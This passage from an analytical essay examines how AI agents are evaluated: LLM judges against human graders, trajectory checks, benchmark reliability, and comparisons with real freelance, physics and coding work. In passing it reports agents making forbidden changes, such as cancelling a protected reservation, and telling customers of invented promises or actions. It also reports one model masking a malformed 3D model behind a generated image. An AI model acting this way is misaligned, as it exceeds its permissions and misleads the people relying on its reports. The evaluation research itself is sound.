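| Passing every run | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% | – |

On task success, the ordinary judge did barely better than a grader that passes everything. Tau2-bench's own score did best, but it still disagreed with human graders on nearly one run in five. It failed runs they considered correct in 11.2% of all cases and passed runs they considered incorrect in 7.0%, so it understated the agents' success slightly more often than it overstated it.

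In 11 of the 120 runs, the agent changed data when it should have refused, for example by cancelling a reservation that the policy protected. Both versions of the judge passed all 11. The commitment check caught all 11, but this was guaranteed because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the task called for none and the annotators thought the decision was wrong. The check was much less useful for other mistakes. It missed 29 of the 53 runs in which the annotators disagreed with the agent's decision. In 25 of those 29, a change was due but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time, such as moving a customer to Wednesday instead of Thursday.

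A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with people about task success in 73.7% of cases and approved only 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. When Im gave it the policy, it caught all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 runs that the annotators considered fully correct.

The human labels are weakest on policy. The annotators initially agreed on only 65.0% of runs, then discussed the criterion and agreed on 74.2%. Cohen's kappa corrects such figures for chance:

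$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. After the discussion, kappa was only 0.306, which implies that the annotators would have agreed on about 63% of runs by chance. The policy column therefore can't show which grader is best, because even people who had read the same policy often disagreed about what counted as a violation. The annotators also worked for the same company. Many papers don't report even this much. In a purposive survey of 55 papers on agent evaluation, Caban found 26 that gave no measure of agreement corrected for chance.

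### What a judge sees and what it checks

A judge can miss a fault because it wasn't shown the relevant step or because it wasn't told to check it. To separate these causes, *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) uses a simulated support desk where the correct label for every run is known in advance. A script produced 100 correct runs, and a program made 300 faulty ones, each by inserting a single fault into a copy of a correct run. The faults included issuing a refund without checking eligibility, refunding the wrong amount, and adding an invented promise to the final reply.

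Four of the six fault types leave the reply unchanged. A judge that read only the customer's request and the reply nevertheless flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. This looks like partial success, but the judge couldn't have detected anything, because it had received exactly the same text as for the correct runs. Mohammadi therefore measures

$$\Delta = \text{share of faulty runs flagged} - \text{share of matching correct runs flagged}$$

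For these four types, $\Delta$ was zero. The judge flagged certain replies whether or not the run was correct, and it flagged 33 of the 100 correct runs. An airline that tested such a judge only on faulty conversations could easily conclude that it worked.

The same model did far better when it was given every step and instructed to check each one. It flagged all 200 faults of these types and none of the 100 correct runs. When it was given every step but instructed to judge only the reply, $\Delta$ fell from 1.00 to 0.69, so the instructions mattered as well as the information.

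However, reading the steps didn't make the judge check the reply. In one run, the agent told the customer that it had cancelled a subscription that didn't appear in the records. The judge read all the steps and approved the run. Mohammadi had used four invented promises. The judge caught one of them in all 8 runs where it appeared, but caught the other three in only 1 of 42 runs. A trajectory judge may therefore need a separate check of what the agent told the customer, such as whether the flight leaves at 5 p.m.

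The perfect result on unchanged replies probably also overstates how well the judge would do in practice, because all the correct runs followed the same script and each faulty run contained one deliberate mistake. When Mohammadi had a real model handle 60 requests, a rule-based checker found problems in 13 runs. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of those 13, and it also flagged 4 of the 47 runs that the checker had passed.

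False alarms also matter more when faults are rare. This judge raised none in 100 correct runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of an airline's conversations contained faults, almost half of the judge's flags could be wrong.

A judge can also get information that the trajectory doesn't contain, by inspecting the environment itself. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, tested such judges on 516 trajectories from 155 tasks, which involved web research, files and databases, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, they recreated the final state so that the judge could open a document or query a table. They compared judges by F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of true positives that it finds:

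$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Access to tools raised GPT-5 mini's score from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. The gains for GPT-5 mini ranged from 1.8 points on databases to 31.2 on presentations.

These scores are less impressive than they may look. If half of the runs are successes, a judge that passes every run gets an F1 of 66.7 (50% precision and 100% recall). The labels on the file and database tasks are roughly balanced, so this baseline is probably about the same there, and GPT-5 mini without tools scored below it on both. The claim that judges with tools consistently beat the best judges without them is also too strong, because Gemini 3 Pro without tools scored 75.1, more than GPT-5 mini with them.

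Extra reasoning didn't reliably help either. GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 with low reasoning effort, 76.0 with medium and 73.8 with high. Newer models may well be better judges, but their users would still have to compare their judgments with people's. Shi and colleagues excluded web research tasks with short, easily verified answers from AJ-Bench because such tasks don't adequately test a judge that uses tools.

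### Several correct routes

Even a perfect judge model would not remove all the difficulty of grading trajectories, because most tasks have more than one correct route. For example, a booking agent might have to look up the customer, the fare rules and the Thursday flights before it charges a card. It can do these lookups in $3! = 6$ orders, and it can sensibly repeat any of them. A benchmark that compares the run with a single reference trajectory would fail most of these routes.

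In Mohammadi's experiment, the basic checker missed all 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the policy. An added rule requiring a fixed sequence of tools caught all 50 and raised no false alarms on the scripted runs. But it also flagged 27 of the 47 runs by the real agent that the basic checker had passed. The rule seemed perfect on the scripted runs because they all took the same route.

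A better approach is to specify only the constraints that matter, such as checking eligibility before issuing a refund. Gaia2's verifier is similar in that it ignores reads. Constraints leave the agent free to explore, but they catch only the mistakes their designers anticipated. Mohammadi's eight rules caught every fault of four types but none of the faults of the other two.

Exploration is hard to grade because the same action can be wasteful in one run and careful in another. All four runs that Mohammadi's step-checking judge flagged against the checker's verdict contained a repeated call. An agent that looks up a booking twice may have lost track, or it may be checking whether a change went through. By contrast, the tool in Sharma and colleagues' audit of tau2-bench marked an agent down for not making such a second check.

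Long logs also make trajectories harder to score in practice. In *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with 73 failed runs from two sets. Those in one set averaged about 82,600 characters, and the longest had more than 360,000. Error messages can mislead, because an agent may recover from a visible error while an earlier misunderstanding goes unnoticed until much later. Rules based only on warnings and errors flagged 56.8% of the failed runs in one set and 31.0% in the other.

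Phan and colleagues shortened each log, kept the suspicious parts, and had a language model find where the run went wrong. In runs where GPT-5 mini flagged a problem, more than 80% of the failures that people had marked were within three steps of a place it identified. An existing tool using the same model reached 45% on one set of runs and 59% on the other. But every run in this test had failed, so the results don't show how often the method would flag a problem in a successful run.

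Shortening a log can also remove evidence that a grader needs. In one of Im's shop runs, a safeguard had to approve changes before the agent made them, but it received only the first 800 characters of each message. The order's status appeared at character 950, so the safeguard couldn't confirm it, rejected a valid change five times, and then ended the conversation. But missing text doesn't fully explain why the ordinary judges disagreed with people, because their agreement hardly changed when Im gave them complete transcripts.

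### What short answers save

GAIA's designers chose short answers partly to avoid grading problems like these. Anyone can run the same marking program and get the same result, without validating a judge or agreeing on a policy for annotators. Answer matching can still go wrong, for example by rejecting a correct answer in an unexpected format. Zhu and colleagues cite one analysis in which assumptions about format lowered scores by 5.3%. That error is small compared with the 38% that an agent could score by doing nothing, and it is usually easy to fix.

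Judges' verdicts can change even when the runs and instructions stay the same. After updating the software that runs the model, Mohammadi repeated the test of the judge that was given only replies. The judge had flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults that left the reply unchanged, but after the update it flagged between 20% and 26%. It also flagged 23 of the 100 correct runs instead of 33. Someone comparing an August score with an October score might have thought the agents had improved.

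Interactive tests have further parts that can change. Caban reports that success rates on tau-bench's shop tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Caban also proposes that losses at different stages multiply. If a benchmark keeps 70% of the valid signal when its designers write the tasks, 80% when a model simulates the user and 75% when a judge grades the run, then only

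$$0.70 \times 0.80 \times 0.75 = 42\%$$

remains. This is a rough illustration, since nobody can yet measure all three percentages for any of the benchmarks Caban examined. It does show why removing the simulated user and the judge can help. But a question benchmark may lose much more at the first stage, if its tasks cover only a small part of what the agent has to do.

The cost argument is strongest for questions answered without tools, which let PACE predict agent scores at a tiny fraction of the cost of running the agents. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) report in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that a full run of the nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard costs more than $47,000. They project that a balanced selection of tasks would rank models about as reliably for around $19,000.

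But the nine benchmarks include GAIA and AssistantBench, which score agents by their answers. Short answers are cheap to grade, but if an agent browses for fifty steps to find one, the evaluator still pays for all fifty. Interactive tests can also be inexpensive when the models are small. Im spent about $88 on 2,160 runs and their basic grading, or roughly four cents per run.

Having a model read the trajectories adds little to this cost. Phan and colleagues' method cost $0.42 for all 73 runs with GPT-5 mini, while the existing tool cost $2.46. It costs more to pay people to check whether the judge is right, as Im did for 120 runs. A benchmark with short answers also needs people to check its questions, but only once, whereas a judge needs checking again whenever its model or instructions change.

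### Precision and coverage

Even if short answers measure only part of what an agent can do, a precise measure of that part may be more useful than a noisy measure of the whole. This depends on how noisy the broader measure is and how closely the part is related to the whole.

Reliability, $\rho$, is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between agents and would persist with other tasks of the same kind. Let $c$ be the correlation between agents' true scores on the test, without any noise, and the outcome that matters, such as how well they handle bookings. If the noise is unrelated to that outcome, the correlation between actual test scores and the outcome is

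$$r = c\sqrt{\rho}$$

Suppose an airline can choose between a large question benchmark and a small set of realistic booking tasks. With invented but plausible figures, the comparison looks like this:

| Test | Relation to booking work ($c$) | Reliability ($\rho$) | Correlation with booking work ($r$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question benchmark | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 50 booking tasks | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
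| 80 booking tasks | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 300 booking tasks | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

With only 50 booking tasks, the airline would do better to use the questions. The two tests are about equally useful at 80 booking tasks, and the booking tasks are clearly better at 300. The reliability figures for the longer tests come from the Spearman–Brown formula, in which making a test $n$ times as long changes its reliability from $\rho$ to $n\rho/(1+(n-1)\rho)$. Adding questions would hardly help the question benchmark, because its correlation with booking work cannot exceed 0.70.

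Real interactive benchmarks may be less noisy than this example assumes. Hardy and colleagues analysed 29,923 runs on the nine benchmarks, covering 54 model settings and 13 harnesses. Reliability for ranking complete agents, meaning specific pairs of model and harness, ranged from 0.935 to 0.994, including on tau-bench's airline setting, which has only 50 tasks. Like correlations between benchmarks, these figures would be lower for agents of similar ability. Still, an airline comparing very different agents doesn't have to choose questions over interactive tests just because interactive scores are noisy.

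For ranking the underlying models, reliability was only 0.148 to 0.841, because changing the harness can change which model does best. The formula for longer tests overestimates the benefit of adding tasks here, because it treats all the noise as coming from the choice of tasks. Hardy and colleagues calculate that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10 on any of the benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, a 300-task test of web browsing, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. Testing each model in more harnesses would raise reliability more than adding tasks.

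Covering more kinds of work can also make rankings of models on varied agent tasks more reliable. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same total number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. How well a model happens to suit any one benchmark would then affect the ranking less.

A benchmark can be highly reliable without measuring the right thing. For example, an agent that does nothing scores 38% on tau-bench's airline tasks every time.

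A precise test is also of little use if it leaves out the behaviour that matters most. Suppose scores on the question benchmark have a true correlation of 0.20 with how well agents avoid forbidden changes to bookings. Even with a reliability of 0.95, the benchmark's observed correlation with that outcome would be about 0.19. An interactive test with a true correlation of 0.95 would do better even with a reliability of 0.10, since $0.95 \times \sqrt{0.10} \approx 0.30$. Neither would be good enough to certify an agent, but adding tasks would substantially improve only the interactive test.

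## Comparisons with real work

Most of the evidence so far compares one test with another. To establish criterion validity, researchers need a measure outside testing, such as whether a client would accept the work. This evidence is scarcer because real work takes a long time to collect and someone has to judge it. Some papers use another benchmark as a stand-in for real work. Roig, for example, found that rankings on traditional benchmarks were a poor guide to how well 35 model configurations handled files, spreadsheets and databases. The study measured that performance with the company's own test, which contained no work ordered by a customer.

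### Physics calculations and freelance projects

The same model can score very differently on two demanding tests. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra gave the right final answer to 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the same model scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on freelance projects.

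The physics problems are much closer to real work than most benchmark questions. Chandra and colleagues asked experts for current research problems with unpublished answers that were easy to check and hard to guess. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. In one, the agent has to calculate a quantity from the theory of black holes in four dimensions. To do this, it has to find a paper on the five-dimensional case, adapt the paper's equations and write a program to solve them. One of that paper's authors needed about a day for the problem. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas without the necessary changes and got the wrong number, so checking the final answer revealed a mistake in an earlier step.

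The agents could search the web and run code. When Chandra and colleagues disabled web search, GPT-6 Astra still solved 46 problems, and they infer that leading models have memorised much of the physics literature. The answers were unpublished, so the models mostly recalled methods. Each agent took each version of the test only once, so a difference of three problems could be due to chance. Some of the reference answers were also wrong at first. In several cases where GPT-6 Astra's answer differed, the experts found errors in their own solutions and the model was right.

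*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients, including 3D models, floor plans, animations and music. The average project took the freelancer 29 hours and cost the client about $600 (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). The agent receives a brief and the client's files, and returns finished files. Human evaluators (three in the original study) then judge, as a reasonable client would, whether the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects on which they judge that it is.

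The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Part of the rise may come from better harnesses. The first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The later tests allowed up to 24 hours, supplied more than 30 professional applications and added a second agent that criticised the work until it judged the work satisfactory or the budget ran out.

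GPT-6 Astra's scores of 98% on the physics problems and 21% on the freelance projects don't show that it can answer questions but can't do jobs, because too much else differs between the tests. The physics problems use text, equations and code, while the projects are mostly visual. An agent that is weak at 3D modelling will do badly on the projects however well it plans, acts and recovers from errors. Both tests also let the agent use tools for hours, and neither has a client who answers questions or changes the brief.

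The scores also mean different things. A physics answer is right or wrong, but an agent's freelance project has to match a freelancer's work. If evaluators compared two equally good professionals and never called a tie, each would win half the time. An agent as good as the freelancers could therefore score far below 100%. This makes 41.3% closer to professional standard than it looks, although ties count in the agent's favour.

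Project length probably explains less than one might expect. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success on the index did not fall as projects took people longer. Agents can finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they can't do some jobs that are quick for people, such as transcribing music. The longest projects may be of kinds that suit agents, so this doesn't show that length has no effect, but it does make it hard to attribute the 21% to the extra hours.

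*FrontierPhysics* (2026), which evaluates agents on physics research from start to finish, would be a better comparison because it is in the same field as TheoPhysEval. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra made an average of 194 tool calls per task, and a task cost about $27, nearly twelve times its average cost on TheoPhysEval with web search. Comparing scores on the two benchmarks would therefore control for the field but not for the amount of work. To isolate the effect of acting, a researcher could give agents two versions of the same floor-plan project, one asking for the bathroom's area and the other for the finished plan.

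Even within physics, an agent that scores 49 out of 50 can't necessarily do a physicist's job. Chandra and colleagues point out that a concrete calculation comes late in research, after someone has chosen a theory and a question worth asking. In their experience, when a problem proves too hard, current agents are poor at replacing it with a simpler and equally interesting one. They acknowledge that they haven't measured this and that other physicists may have had different experiences.

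### Who judges the work

Impressive output can also hide bad work in freelance projects. One project asks for a floor plan, a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of the result. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture, but made it with an image generator. An evaluator who looked only at the picture would have missed that the actual 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures.

The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an agent that opens both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the work. It adjusted the agent until the agent's overall pass rate for four earlier models matched the human evaluators', then tested it on two newer models.

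| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models much as the human evaluators did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but gave the newer models more than twice the scores that the humans gave them. The Center for AI Safety says this is because inspecting such work requires the same skill with professional software that the agents lack. A client could therefore use the judge to choose an agent, but not to predict how many projects would come back unusable.

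The choice of work matters at least as much as the choice of judge. Brand and Burnham compared the index with two other benchmarks of paid work in February 2026:

| | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Freelance projects, mostly multimedia | Banking, consulting and law | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing |
| Origin of the tasks | Real projects | Written by experts | Written by experts |
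| Average human time | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Method of judging | Experts compare with human work | A model checks a list of facts | Experts compare with human work |
| Top score | 4% | 30% | 74% |

These were the top scores in the same month, though not all from the same model. Someone who judged agents by only one of the three benchmarks would have concluded that they could do almost no real work or most of it, depending on the benchmark. The shortest tasks were not the easiest, and all three benchmarks gave the agent a single fixed prompt. Brand and Burnham expect agents to become more useful as scores on these benchmarks rise, but mainly for isolated tasks that someone else defines and checks.

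High scores on work-like tasks can also overstate what agents contribute. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, GPT-5.2 reached parity with experts on GDPval while the economic effects of AI remained limited. This gap is only weak evidence against GDPval as a measure of ability, because companies can take years to reorganise work around a capable tool. But it is a good reason not to read a 74% score as a forecast of how many jobs agents will take over.

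### Benchmark gains and users' ratings

Another outside measure is the opinion of people who use an agent for their own work. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, studied more than 36,000 sessions in which about 15,000 people worked with the coding agent OpenHands. Whenever the agent finished a piece of work, the interface prompted the user to rate it from one to five stars. In two experiments, the researchers randomly assigned each conversation to one of two models, first Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Claude Sonnet 4, and later Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5.

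They then matched users' tasks with seven benchmarks and checked whether the newer model's benchmark gains coincided with gains in users' ratings. A plus sign in the table means the newer model did better.

| Kind of work | Claude 3.7 to Claude 4: users | Claude 3.7 to Claude 4: benchmark | Claude 4 to GPT-5: users | Claude 4 to GPT-5: benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing code | +24.2% | +22.8% | +4.0% | +21.8% |
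| Fixing automated builds and tests | +20.0% | −4.4% | +24.1% | +28.9% |
| Fixing bugs | +15.7% | +12.4% | +7.5% | +1.8% |
| Fixing vaguely described bugs | +14.1% | +9.7% | −6.1% | +15.8% |
| Deep research | +11.6% | 0.0% | −7.8% | +14.6% |
| Administrative tasks | +4.1% | +2.3% | −4.6% | −0.8% |
| Writing code from scratch | +0.6% | −5.5% | −17.9% | +19.0% |

Chen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.66 between the two kinds of gain in the first comparison and −0.11 in the second. Both figures are imprecise because they cover only seven kinds of work, and a 95% interval around 0.66 runs from about −0.2 to 0.9. The second figure is also doubtful because the paper's table lists it as −0.18, while the seven pairs of numbers in that table have a correlation of about +0.3. The data therefore don't show that better benchmark scores went with worse ratings across kinds of work.

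A simpler and more reliable result is that GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks, yet users rated it 7.8% lower overall. A company choosing between them by benchmark scores would have picked the model that programmers liked less.

Short answers can't explain this disagreement. Results on GAIA, the deep research benchmark, did conflict with users' judgments in the second comparison. But the other six benchmarks require agents to change code or carry out office tasks. The largest conflict in the table is on one of these, writing code from scratch, so an agent can do well on an interactive benchmark and still be frustrating to work with.

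One likely reason is that most of the benchmarks give the agent a clear task to finish alone, whereas users in this study sent a median of ten messages per session. In rated sessions with GPT-5, users sent 32% fewer messages than with Claude Sonnet 4 and sent finished code to their projects 16% less often. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that users gave up earlier. Speed may also have contributed, because GPT-5 ran at high reasoning effort, the setting at which it scored zero on Gaia2's timed tasks.

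Ratings are an imperfect measure of good work. Users rated only about 5% of sessions, and those who left ratings tended to send more messages. The correlation between ratings and whether the session ended in saved or shared code was only about 0.1. A user may also give five stars to a pleasant agent whose code contains an unnoticed bug.

The trajectories were also a poor guide to users' opinions. When the researchers gave three language models the full record of a session and asked them to predict the user's rating, the predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.14 to 0.23. The best statistical model, which used 15 features such as the user's mood and whether the agent had followed instructions, reached a correlation of only 0.29. Trajectory scoring may detect broken rules well but still be a poor measure of user satisfaction.

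### Work that is easy to check

Short answers and database comparisons both need tasks that a program can check. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested for METR whether progress on such tasks carries over to work that is harder to score. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks double about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

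Models are also improving at the hard-to-score tasks, but they are still weaker at them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

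This division differs from the one between answering and acting. Models are weak at scoring arguments, even though this requires no write actions and the output can be a single number. They are strong at long coding tasks, which may require hundreds of changes to files. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, is easiest to use on tasks where a program can recognise success. Benchmark designers prefer these tasks too, because a program can score them. GAIA, which scores answers, and SWE-bench, which tests changed code, may therefore both overstate what agents can do in work that needs judgement.

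Task difficulty still complicates the comparison. Designing an evaluation that experts at METR would want to use is hard for people too, so the result would be easier to interpret alongside the share of human proposals that the same staff found useful. The experiments show that progress on checkable tasks doesn't transfer fully, but not how much of the remaining gap comes from the difficulty of checking success.

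### Epoch's own tasks

Employers can avoid some of these problems by testing agents on work the employers already know how to judge. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested models on its staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch held them to the standards it expects of human work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the scoring rubric on average. Earlier, a senior researcher at Epoch had tried to give AI parts of his own job, and it failed every task.

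For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong tested six models in November 2026, including the two that lead Epoch's index of combined benchmark scores. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. Even the two leading models' output therefore needed further human work before Epoch could use it.

An average rubric score has a similar limit. A score of 65% could come from an agent that completes 65% of tasks perfectly and fails the rest, which would save a lot of work, or from one that meets 65% of the requirements on every task, which might produce nothing an employer could accept. A booking agent that finds the right customer and the right flight but charges the wrong card meets two of three requirements, but the airline still has to refund the customer. Epoch's standard for its employees is therefore more informative than the 65%. However, it is one employer's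 standard for one kind of office work, and none of the tasks described involves a customer's money.
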